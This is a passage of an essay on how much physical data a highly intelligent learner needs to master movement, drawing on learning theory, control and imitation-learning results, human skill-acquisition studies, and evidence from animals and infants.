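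A robot that picks its own trials can start by gripping the glass at 10 newtons. The robot then tries 15 if the glass slips, or 5 if it holds. Each trial halves the remaining range, so seven trials narrow it to less than 0.2 newtons. In general, reaching a precision of e takes about log2(1/e) chosen trials, compared with about 1/e random ones. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that means about 10 chosen trials or 1,000 random ones.

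Choosing experiments can save even more data. The two rules that differ in 1 case in 100 took 300 random samples to tell apart, but a learner that knows which case they differ on, and can bring it about, needs only one. A clever learner with a body can therefore avoid even the sampling that a better prior would still require. More intelligence probably helps a lot here, since designing an informative experiment requires thinking ahead about what each hypothesis predicts. For example, Cavendish designed an apparatus that detected the gravitational pull between lead balls, which a webcam pointed at two apples would never have shown.

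Even a learner that chooses its trials needs at least log2(1/e) of them on average if each trial has a yes-or-no result and every value is equally likely, because each result carries at most one bit. The robot can get around this limit with a better sensor, for example by slowly loosening its grip and recording the force at which the glass begins to slide. Choosing doesn't help with the unrelated jars, because no jar is more informative than any other. Some trials also can't be repeated on the same object. A robot looking for the force that cracks an egg breaks an egg each time it goes too far.

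Noise sets a separate minimum on the data a learner needs. If a camera locates a bolt with a typical error of 2 millimetres, and the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a typical error of 2/√n millimetres. Reducing the error to 0.2 millimetres takes 100 readings, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 10,000. For noise that follows a bell curve, no unbiased way of combining the readings does better. At 30 frames a second, though, 100 readings take only about three seconds.

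Prior knowledge can also reduce this number. Suppose the robot is measuring the width of a bolt head with the same 2 millimetres of noise, and it knows the head is either 8 or 10 millimetres wide. It then only has to decide whether the average is above or below 9 millimetres, and 11 readings are enough to get that right 95% of the time. But if the camera is slightly out of line, every reading has the same error, and averaging a million of them won't remove it. The robot would have to notice the problem and check the width another way, perhaps by touching the bolt.

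### Learning to control an unfamiliar body

The limits so far apply to learning of any kind. Movement has some of its own, because a controller has to act well while it is still learning. Control theorists study this in a simplified setting called the linear-quadratic regulator, in which

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise.

Here x is the state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and u is the set of commands to the motors. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the commands change it. The learner isn't given either matrix. Each step adds a penalty for distance from the target and for effort. Regret is the learner's total penalty over T steps minus that of the best controller for the system.

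Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best possible regret grows as

√(m²·s·T),

where m is the number of commands and s is the number of quantities in the state, leaving out constants and logarithms. Some researchers had conjectured that the regret could grow only logarithmically, which would be far slower. The result rules that out for a learner that starts without knowing A and B.

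A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the controller always applies the command u = −x, so the next state is (a − b)·x plus noise. The coefficient (a − b) is 0.5 both when a = 1 and b = 0.5 and when a = 1.2 and b = 0.7. These two systems call for different controllers, but a learner that always uses this command can never determine which one it has. To find out, it must sometimes apply a different command, which lowers performance.

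The square root comes from balancing the two sources of loss. If the learner adds random probing with variance v, the probing adds about v·T to the total loss. The remaining uncertainty about the system adds about 1/v, because more probing gives better estimates. The sum is smallest when v is 1/√T, and each source then adds about √T.

Simchowitz and Foster also found that simple random probing already achieves this rate, so in this setting a cleverer experimenter would not learn much faster than a crude one. With the wet glass, by contrast, choosing trials well cut 100 attempts to seven. In the linear system, noise blurs every reading and probing in any direction takes effort, so no single test is decisive.

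More knowledge does help. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, showed that regret grows only as a power of log T if the learner knows B, that is, what its commands do. In the example, a learner that knew b could work out a from the observed difference. A learner that knew a could usually work out b too, but not if the best controller does nothing, because it can't find out what a command does without giving it. Cassel and colleagues proved that, for a similar reason, the square-root limit can still apply when B is the only unknown. Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder (2022), in *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems*, achieved the slower growth with both matrices unknown by periodically giving the controller a hint from outside.

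Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, worked out all the ways regret can grow for a family of linear systems that the learner observes only partly. If the same controller is best for every system in the family, regret stops growing. Otherwise it grows logarithmically, as some power of the number of steps T, or in direct proportion to T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret would be about 14 with logarithmic growth, 100 with the cube-root growth in one of Liu's examples, 1,000 with square-root growth, and a million with proportional growth.

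Proportional growth means the learner never improves. In Liu's example, an unknown number affects a part of the system that counts toward the learner's performance but no sensor measures. The learner's readings would be the same whatever the number was, so no amount of intelligence or data would help, and the only remedy is another sensor.

The square-root law is compatible with learning control from little data. If the total extra cost over T steps grows as √T, the average per step falls as 1/√T. At 100 steps a second, a million steps take less than three hours. Most of the improvement comes early, which fits with some robots adapting to an unfamiliar body within seconds. The dependence on the body is also modest. Doubling the numbers of both state variables and motor commands multiplies the time needed to reach a given average by eight. A seven-jointed arm, with 14 positions and speeds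 and 7 motor commands, has 294 unknown numbers in its A and B.

Simchowitz and Foster's upper limit doesn't apply to a hand fitting a pipe, because real arms are not linear, especially when they touch things, and because the method starts with a controller that already keeps the system stable. The lower limit still applies to any broader class of problems that includes the linear ones, but it is too weak to give the data-bound side much support.

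### Learning only from demonstrations

Robots that learn from demonstrations face a harsher limit. A trained policy makes small mistakes, and each one takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it is likely to make a larger one. The damage is mild for tasks made of discrete choices, like text. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) cites a bound for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner's shortfall is at most about T·ln(H)/n, where T is the number of steps, H the number of possible policies and n the number of demonstrations. This is the finite-rule formula multiplied by T.

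Movements are continuous, and errors in imitating continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks of T steps in which the error in action is at least about 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the error on the demonstrations is inversely proportional to their number, a 100-step task would need about 130 times as many demonstrations to compensate. These systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. If the system can be unstable, the error can double at every step.

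The proof uses two possible worlds in which the expert's demonstrations look the same. The expert in each world would correct a certain kind of error but never makes it, so the recordings don't show the correction. The correction that works in one world makes the error worse in the other. In a one-dimensional version by Simchowitz and colleagues, an uncorrected error grows by the same factor at each step in both worlds, but in one of them it also switches sides each time. If the factor is 1.5 and the error starts at 1 millimetre, the right correction removes it in one step. The wrong one triples it at every step, so after seven steps the robot is more than two metres off.

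The learner here lacks a single bit of information, which is whether the error flips. Thinking harder about the demonstrations won't supply it, because they are identical in both worlds, but one step of experience will. The robot can watch what happens to its error, work out the factor and the direction, and cancel the error on the next step. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this works even if the robot doesn't know the factor in advance.

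A learner can avoid the result for stable systems in other ways too. The result assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics (how the system responds to commands), that it can't try anything out, and that its policy is a smooth function of the present state, with no memory. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common technique called action chunking also works. The robot carries out several actions in a row before it looks again, which gives small errors time to die away before the policy can react badly to them. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast inner controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy specifies.

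In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary behavioural cloning controlled the system worse as their scores on held-out demonstrations improved. Random movements beat every trained policy, because the system settled down unless something kept disturbing it. This shows that the problem was how the policy reacted to its own errors, which a better learning method could fix.

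Unstable systems are harder. With enough dimensions, the exponential growth holds for every learner that has only the expert's normal demonstrations, even one whose policy has a memory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data has to change because no change to the algorithm can help. They add random noise to the expert's commands during some of the recordings, so that the recordings include small errors and the expert's recoveries from them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the more usual remedy, DAgger, in which engineers run the trained policy, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and train it again with the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that these repeated consultations are not necessary in theory, and that plain noise worked about as well or better on two simulated bodies.

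The imitation results, then, are mainly about the kind of data a very intelligent learner needs. A million flawless demonstrations can leave out a fact that one clumsy attempt would reveal. This supports the data-bound side in one respect, because it shows that a learner needs some contact unless it already knows the dynamics, but it doesn't show that the learner needs much contact.

### What a learner has to measure

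General facts, such as how threads engage or why rust increases friction, are the same for every pipe. Somebody once had to learn them from the physical world, but each new learner can get them from its prior. The learner still has to measure whatever varies between objects and can't be inferred from what it sees or has read, such as the friction in this valve, the wear on this thread, the weight of this toolbox, and the play in its own wrist today. It also has to measure some of these again later, because wear and friction change.

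These quantities may contain very little information. Suppose a toolbox weighs between 1 and 32 kilograms and the robot needs to know its weight to within 10%. The robot has to distinguish about 17 values, which takes roughly four bits. A coefficient of friction between 0.1 and 1 takes about three and a half bits at the same precision. A day's work with 50 fittings, each with four unknown quantities of five bits, would involve 1,000 bits. A single 12-bit force sensor that takes 100 readings a second produces 1,200 bits every second.

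The sensor's readings are noisy and mostly repeat each other, and the robot has to touch all 50 fittings to get the relevant ones. At ten seconds a fitting, that is a little over eight minutes of contact, much of which would be part of the job anyway. This crude estimate assumes the learner already knows which quantities matter and how each one affects the work. Without that knowledge, the same learner could again have to choose among 2^1000 rules and need hundreds of hours for one skill. The theory does not specify how much physical data a learner needs to acquire that prior knowledge.

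## Whether more intelligent people and animals learn movements faster

The second premise of the efficient-learner argument is that people learn new skills quickly because of a general ability to learn. If so, people who do well on intelligence tests should need less practice than others to learn a movement, and animals with large brains should need less than animals with small ones.

Most of the evidence from people consists of correlations between test scores and performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict who performs well, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with the scores, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

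### Early and late practice

US Air Force psychologists did the classic studies in the 1950s. In *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test* (1954), Fleishman and Hempel analysed scores from eight stages of practice on the Complex Coordination Test, in which a trainee moves an aircraft-style stick and pedals to match patterns of lights. They compared these scores with results on 18 other tests and found nine underlying abilities. Fewer abilities mattered late in practice, and they were different from the ones that mattered early.

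From this and similar studies, Fleishman concluded that broad mental abilities determine how well people do at first, that perceptual and motor abilities matter more later, and that practice creates a new ability specific to the task. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) reports that the task-specific ability disappeared when newer statistical methods were applied to Fleishman's data. The other two conclusions partly held up for simple tasks that stay the same from one attempt to the next. On three such tasks, the link between performance and perceptual speed (how fast someone can find and compare symbols) weakened with practice, while the link with speed of arm movement grew stronger. The old data did not allow a direct test of general intelligence.

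Ackerman had proposed an explanation in 1988. A beginner has to reason out what the task requires. Perceptual speed matters most while the learner turns this understanding into quick routines. Once the routines run automatically, people differ mainly in how fast they can move. General ability should therefore predict performance best at the start, perceptual speed in the middle, and reaction speed at the end.

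Two of Ackerman's experiments tested this on students. In one, the students saw two-letter codes for positions on a number pad and pressed the matching keys. In the other, they ran a simulated airport from a keyboard, landing planes under six rules about matters such as weather and fuel.

| | Number pad | Simulated airport |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 65 |
| Practice | 810 trials | 3 hours |
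| Average response time, first to last session | 1.25 to 0.73 seconds | 16.2 to 5.1 seconds |
| Standard deviation (spread between students) | 0.24 to 0.12 seconds | 9.2 to 2.1 seconds |

In both experiments, general or reasoning ability correlated moderately with performance at the start and more weakly by the end, while the correlation with reaction speed rose. In the airport experiment, the correlation with perceptual speed rose and then fell, as Ackerman predicted, but the number-pad results for perceptual speed were noisy.

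The brighter students were faster at first, and the others partly caught up. A bright student therefore needs fewer attempts to reach a passable level, but an intelligence test is less useful for predicting who will be fastest after hours of practice. The others also caught up less than it appears from the table, because everyone's times shrank. Relative to the average time, the spread fell only from 19% to 16% on the number pad, and from 57% to 41% at the airport.

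These experiments are a weak test of physical learning, because every student could already press a key and had to learn only which key to press and when. The growing importance of reaction speed also doesn't show that mastering a movement takes a lot of data. Ackerman defines psychomotor ability by the limits of a person's body, measured on tasks where the person knows the response in advance. For a robot, such limits depend mostly on its motors and sensors.

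Ackerman's theory also predicts that general ability will stay important when the task keeps changing, because the learner must work out something new each time. Ackerman's earlier experiments supported this. Someone who tightens identical bolts all day should eventually stop benefiting much from reasoning ability, but a plumber who repairs old houses should keep benefiting. This is encouraging for the efficient-learner side, because the physical work that is hardest to automate tends to be varied.

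### Whether the advantage lasts at work

Later reviews disagree about how far the early advantage fades. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) pooled studies of how well ability tests predict performance at different times. After statistical corrections, the median correlation fell by 0.29 between the first and last measurements. A drop of that size would take a correlation of 0.4 down to about 0.1.

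The pooled studies covered mental skills as well as physical ones, so they support Fleishman less strongly than they seem to. Hulin and colleagues also point out that people's abilities may change. If so, a test taken years ago could predict performance less well even though ability matters as much as ever.

Studies of people at work show a smaller decline. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) covers 10,088 US military personnel in 31 jobs, who had taken hands-on tests of their work. The correlation between these results and scores on the military's entrance test, which covers maths and verbal skills, was 0.34 for people in their first year, 0.21 in the second, 0.19 in the third, and 0.22 after that. In an analysis of everyone together, experience barely changed the benefit of a high entrance test score.

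An earlier analysis of the same military project, also described by Hambrick and colleagues, found that even after more than three years, the lowest-scoring group never reached the level at which the highest-scoring group started. This is a large practical difference, given that the correlations account for only about 4% to 12% of the variation. But each experience group contained different people. If those who struggled tended to leave, the later groups would look more alike than if everyone had stayed.

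In a separate study of 1,474 soldiers working as tank crew, tank repairers, supply specialists and cooks, the correlation between intelligence and scores on hands-on tests stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 for the first five years on the job. Among civilian workers, the correlation between intelligence and supervisors' ratings was still 0.20 after ten years or more.

These results are evidence against the idea that intelligence only helps beginners, but they don't show that it helps people learn movements. Repairing a tank takes diagnosis and memory as well as hand skill, and a hands-on test measures them together. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that general ability may stop mattering for the parts of a job that never change but keep mattering for the parts that vary. A direct test of Ackerman's theory on civilian job data gave mixed results. The correlation with intelligence fell with experience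 in simple jobs, as the theory predicts, but rose slightly in jobs that required a high tolerance for repetition.

Surgery and sport depend more on movement, but the evidence is poor. Among 48 surgeons with little experience of a simulated operation done through a camera, spatial ability (the ability to picture shapes in space) had a correlation of 0.39 with skill. Among 45 more experienced surgeons, the correlation was 0.02. That looks like the pattern Ackerman predicts, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. In another study, spatial ability had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance on a cutting task, in both novices and experienced surgeons. A review of 52 studies found no single test that reliably predicted surgical technique.

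Scores on an intelligence test had a correlation of −0.04 with later professional performance among 762 elite college American football players. But these players had already been selected for athletic skill over many years. Those who learned slowly from instruction had to be exceptional in some other way to reach that level, so intelligence could easily benefit ordinary beginners even if it made no difference in this sample. The evidence from piano sight-reading, which requires fast finger movements as well as reading, is somewhat clearer. Among 57 pianists, hours of practice accounted for 45% of the variation in skill, and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) for another 7.4%. Better working memory helped about equally whether pianists had practised a lot or a little.

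Some results contradict Ackerman's basic pattern. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* compared people who trained alone with people who trained in pairs. The link between cognitive ability and performance grew over the training sessions in both groups, but performance depended more on psychomotor ability among those who trained alone. The proposed explanation is that training in pairs replaced some hands-on practice with social and mental work. If so, general ability can compensate for some missing practice, at least on that task. The efficient-learner side needs this kind of substitution, though the training still included physical practice.

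### Ten million cigars

People who already know exactly what to do keep getting faster for a very long time. The best-known example comes from a 1959 paper by the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, traced the data to ten women who operated cigar-making machines in the same workshop. (A popular version has one man rolling cigars in Cuba.) The more cigars a woman had made, the less time she took to make each one, and times were still falling slightly after ten million cigars.

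If a cigar takes eight seconds, ten million take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. Taken at face value, that is an enormous appetite for physical data. But most of the gain came far earlier, as the usual formula for such curves shows. The power law of practice is

T = a·P^(−b) + c,

where T is the time a task takes, P is the number of times the person has done it, c is the time that no amount of practice could reduce further, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. Suppose a is 27 seconds, b is 0.3 and c is 3 seconds.

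| Times done | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 9.8 seconds |
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds |
| 1 million | 3.4 seconds |
| 10 million | 3.2 seconds |

In this invented example, the first hundred attempts bring three quarters of all the improvement possible through practice. The last nine million attempts save about a fifth of a second, which might matter to an employer who pays by the cigar but not to a household that wants a leak fixed. As with driving, the amount of practice needed depends heavily on the standard required.

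Later researchers have questioned the formula itself. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that an exponential curve fits individual learners better,

T = a·e^(−b·P) + c,

with the same meanings for T, P and c. In this curve, each attempt removes a fixed share of the time that practice can still save. If that share is 1%, less than 1% of the possible saving is left after 500 attempts. Under a power law the share keeps shrinking, so improvement drags on.

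The power law may look right partly because psychologists average over people. Fast learners level off early, while slow learners keep improving and pull the average down for much longer, so the average curve can have a long tail even if no individual's curve does. When researchers repeated an old experiment in which people trace a shape they can see only in a mirror, an exponential curve fitted the 16 individuals better, but a power law fitted their average better. Crossman's data are especially prone to this kind of problem, because the ten women had different amounts of experience and slow workers may have been less likely to stay long enough to make ten million cigars.

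Some of the improvement over 11 years could also come from bodily change, such as stronger hands, and a robot wouldn't need data for that. But bodily change can't be the whole explanation, since Crossman found similar curves for adding digits and sorting cards, which take little strength. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) describe a computer program, which has no body, that also improved with practice. It got faster at a reaction task by chunking, or combining steps that often occur together into a single unit.

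Crossman instead proposed that people vary their method at random and keep whatever turns out to be faster. In the simplest version, every attempt is an independent random draw, so the chance that attempt n is the best so far is 1/n. After a thousand attempts, the next one has about a one in a thousand chance of being the best yet. When Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a random search like Crossman's, improvements became rarer in a way that both the power law and the exponential curve fitted almost perfectly, so a good fit to either formula is weak evidence of how people learn.

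If Crossman was right, a more intelligent learner could save a great deal of practice by working out which method is likely to be faster, much as the robot chose which grip forces to try, instead of stumbling on it. In that case, the cigar makers' long practice would mostly reflect how slow undirected search is, rather than how many cigars a learner has to make. Nobody has measured how much of their improvement came from this kind of search.

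### Learning to learn

Animals can also become faster learners without any change in their general intelligence, as Harry Harlow showed with monkeys in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949). In each problem, a monkey chose between two different objects, one of which always covered food. A monkey can solve such a problem after a single choice, by staying with the first object if it covered food and switching to the other if it didn't.

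At first the monkeys did little better than chance on their second choice. After more than 300 problems, each with a new pair of objects, they got the second choice right more than 90% of the time. By then they needed only about one trial to learn a new problem, which is the minimum. But it took thousands of earlier trials to reach that point, and because picking up an object was easy for them from the start, they had learned a rule about what to do rather than a new movement.

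In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* (2009), Daniel Braun, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues found a similar effect in movement itself. People moved a hand to steer a cursor towards a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path by an angle that varied at random around zero, so no single correction would have worked throughout. They later adapted to a fixed rotation they had not practised faster than people without the varied practice. They also had less trouble switching to the opposite rotation, which normally causes a lot of interference.

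Braun and colleagues argue that people had learned the structure the tasks shared. Someone who knows nothing about how the cursor responds might have to consider any combination of stretching, skewing and rotation. In two dimensions, describing a general distortion takes four numbers, while describing a rotation takes only one. Varied practice taught people to look for that one number, so they had less to learn, as a learner with a better prior does in learning theory.

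This complicates the second premise. People who adapt quickly to a new tool may do so because they are generally clever, or because they have already used hundreds of tools. A single experiment with adults cannot separate these explanations, since every adult has decades of experience with varied movements. Braun's result shows that prior experience of movement can produce quick adaptation without any increase in general intelligence. It also means that some of what looks like a fast learning method in people is knowledge they had already gained from physical data.

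### Brain size and learning speed

The link between intelligence and simple learning looks even weaker when species are compared. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons and a person has about 86 billion, yet a bee can learn in a few visits which colour marks food. When the psychologist W. F. Angermeier compared how many rewards different animals needed to learn a simple response, honeybees needed the fewest and human infants the most.

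In their 2009 review *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue that much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats circuits that a small one already has. The extra circuits can give an animal sharper senses and finer muscle control without making it learn a simple association any faster.

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrate species. One species might do worse on a test because the test suited its senses, limbs or motivation less well. Rats, for example, are slow to form learning sets like those of Harlow's monkeys when the problems are visual, but much faster when the problems involve smells.

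Simple learning tasks are a weak test because they leave little for intelligence to improve. Finding out which of two colours comes with food takes one bit of information. A bee that learns this in a few visits is already close to the minimum, so a brain a thousand times larger couldn't save many trials. An advantage from intelligence would have to show up in tasks with many possible solutions, or in what an animal can carry over from one task to another.

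In *When Ontogeny Recapitulates Phylogeny*, Sandra Heldstab and colleagues (2020) studied how hand skills develop in 36 primate species. Species with larger brains mastered more complex ways of handling objects, but took longer to do so. Large-brained primates grow up slowly in general, so the extra years may reflect a slowly maturing brain more than a need for extra practice. Still, the finding is the opposite of what one would expect if greater intelligence simply meant learning each movement sooner.

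People can learn much more complex skills than bees can, so the speed with which bees learn colours is no reason to dismiss general ability. But the evidence supports only part of the second premise. General ability helps people understand a new task quickly, and it keeps helping when the task varies. There is little sign that it shortens the practice needed to make a movement fast and smooth, except perhaps by suggesting a better method to practise. A new kind of AI might differ from all people far more than they differ from one another, so these correlations can't rule out a learner that also masters movements quickly. Still, given these correlations, people who expect such a learner can't cite human intelligence as proof that general ability is enough.

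## Knowledge that people and animals bring to a new movement

People who had practised with many cursor rotations learned the next one faster, although they had become no more intelligent. Adults bring much more knowledge than that to most new tasks. They know that things fall, that solid objects block each other, and roughly what their own hands can do. They learned some of this as children, and some of it may be inborn. If this knowledge explains most of why people learn quickly, a machine with a better learning method but without the knowledge would still learn slowly.

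### Taking the knowledge away

Researchers can measure how much prior knowledge helps by changing a task so that the knowledge no longer applies. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told the players nothing about the goal. In most versions they changed only how things looked, so the layout and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

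| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects look misleading (monsters look like coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
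| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding which patches were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were. With every cue hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because it leaves out the people who quit.

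To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version of the game. The program had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to it. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its network was designed on the assumption that they would.

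These cues leave much of people's advantage over the same program unexplained. On another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500, still about 600 times fewer than the program. Hiding every visual cue in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. If it did the same in the small game, people would still need over 100 times fewer key presses than the program.

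That remainder could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge that the experiment left in place, such as which way things fall and what the arrow keys do. Turning the whole game on its side raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. Dubey and colleagues then built a version that combined the hidden cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they could barely finish it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Part of the gap is also due to the program, which used a 2017 method that later ones have far surpassed. The experiment therefore gives a minimum for how much prior knowledge helps, and a better way of learning could still explain much of the remainder.

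Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving the knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did roughly the reverse in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). They built basic knowledge about objects and goals into a game-playing program called EMPA. EMPA starts with the assumptions that the world consists of objects of various kinds, that each kind moves in its own way, that something may happen when two objects touch, and that a game can be won or lost. It has to learn the details. With only ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games fit these assumptions, so identifying the right one takes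 about 125 bits of information.

EMPA scores possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far. It then plans how to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch, because those contacts reveal the most about the unknown rules. Before acting, it simulates moves using its best guess at the rules.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, using a score for learning efficiency:

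(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

EMPA scored within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games and beat people on about two thirds of them. A standard deep-learning program, DDQN, was more than 1,000 times less efficient than people on 45 games. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two and had not won the other three after a million.

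To get this result, EMPA needed both its built-in knowledge and a good way of using it to decide what to try. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random moves, it failed badly at games that require doing several things in the right order, although its assumptions about objects had not changed.

EMPA also had advantages that no robot has. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described its hypotheses in the same language the games were written in, so it could always express the correct rules. Nobody has written a comparable language for corroded valves. EMPA didn't need manual skill either, because it only had to press keys.

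### What newborn animals can do

Newborn animals are better evidence about controlling a body because they have had almost no time to practise. *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development* reports that foals left undisturbed with their mothers first stood 16 to 111 minutes after birth. Wild bison calves take about 11 minutes on average to stand, according to *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management*.

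In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He gives the example of deer mice, whose burrows differ greatly between closely related species. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Even animals that can walk soon after birth still adjust how they walk. In *How innate is locomotion in precocial animals?* (2017), Vanden Hole, Goyens and colleagues filmed 14 piglets walking down a short corridor at ten ages, from birth to four days. After correcting for body size, they found that the speed and timing of the piglets' steps settled within four hours, and that most measures changed little after two hours. They concluded that walking in pigs is not entirely innate.

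The films can't show whether the piglets were learning or their nervous systems were still maturing. Even if it was all learning, a piglet needed at most four hours of physical data, including time spent resting and feeding. That is about as fast as anyone expects of a superintelligent robot. A pig can do it because it starts with nearly the right controller, so a learner can need very little marginal data without being very intelligent.

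### Two and a half million steps

*A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (2009) found that human babies, who take about a year to walk, are on schedule for a mammal with such a large brain. Their late start is therefore weak evidence that they learn slowly or have little inborn skill. Across 24 species, adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variation in the time from conception to walking. Foals walk on their first day because their brains are more mature at birth. As *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains, large hoofed animals evolved longer pregnancies instead of faster brain development.

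Human newborns also have some of the muscle control needed for walking. Vanden Hole and colleagues cite evidence that two basic patterns of muscle activity, one for supporting the body and one for swinging the leg, are present at birth in people and rats. The remaining patterns take months or years to appear in people.

Babies nevertheless practise walking a great deal. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that infants aged 12 to 19 months, filmed at play, averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The study covered 151 infants, who were on the move for about 32% of the time, according to *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012). At those hourly rates, six hours of play a day would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

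Balance keeps improving for up to six months after a child starts to walk alone, according to *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters*. At the rate Adolph and colleagues measured, those six months would include about 2.5 million steps, 18,000 falls and 350 hours of movement. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* cites a lower estimate of 9,000 steps a day, which would make the total 1.6 million steps.

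Toddlers may practise walking more than they need to in order to learn it. They walk to reach things, and would keep doing so even if they had nothing left to learn. Their bodies and brains are also growing, so some of the improvement would probably come with less practice. Still, practice seems to matter. In a 1972 experiment by Zelazo and colleagues, babies who exercised the newborn stepping reflex every day walked earlier than other babies.

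Some robots have learned to walk from about an hour of physical practice, but toddlers learn more than a steady gait. Adolph (2008) points out that real ground can be sloped or slippery, or can give way, so a fixed set of movements would work badly for a child. Toddlers walk in short bursts along irregular paths, which gives them the kind of varied practice that helped people with the rotated cursor.

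Some of what babies learn about movement applies only to the posture they learned it in. Experienced crawlers slide safely down a steep slope, but when the same babies have just begun to walk, about half the time they stand up at the top, walk over the edge and fall. They have to relearn what their bodies can do when upright. An adult would be unlikely to make this mistake, so understanding may replace some of this practice.

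### What fits in a genome

It isn't obvious how a genome could hold a skill like walking. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which amounts to storing each letter as a whole byte. Even 3 gigabytes is far too small for the weights of a leading AI model, which fill terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution probably supplied the brain's counterparts of hyperparameters (settings that control how a network learns) and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces). On this view, people inherit learning rules and drives, and acquire the contents of the brain during life.

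Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain itself:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections.
2. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits.
3. Listing all the connections therefore takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body. Zador uses much the same arithmetic as Patel but concludes that the genome can contain rules for making the connections, even though it can't list them. A short rule can wire up a very large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

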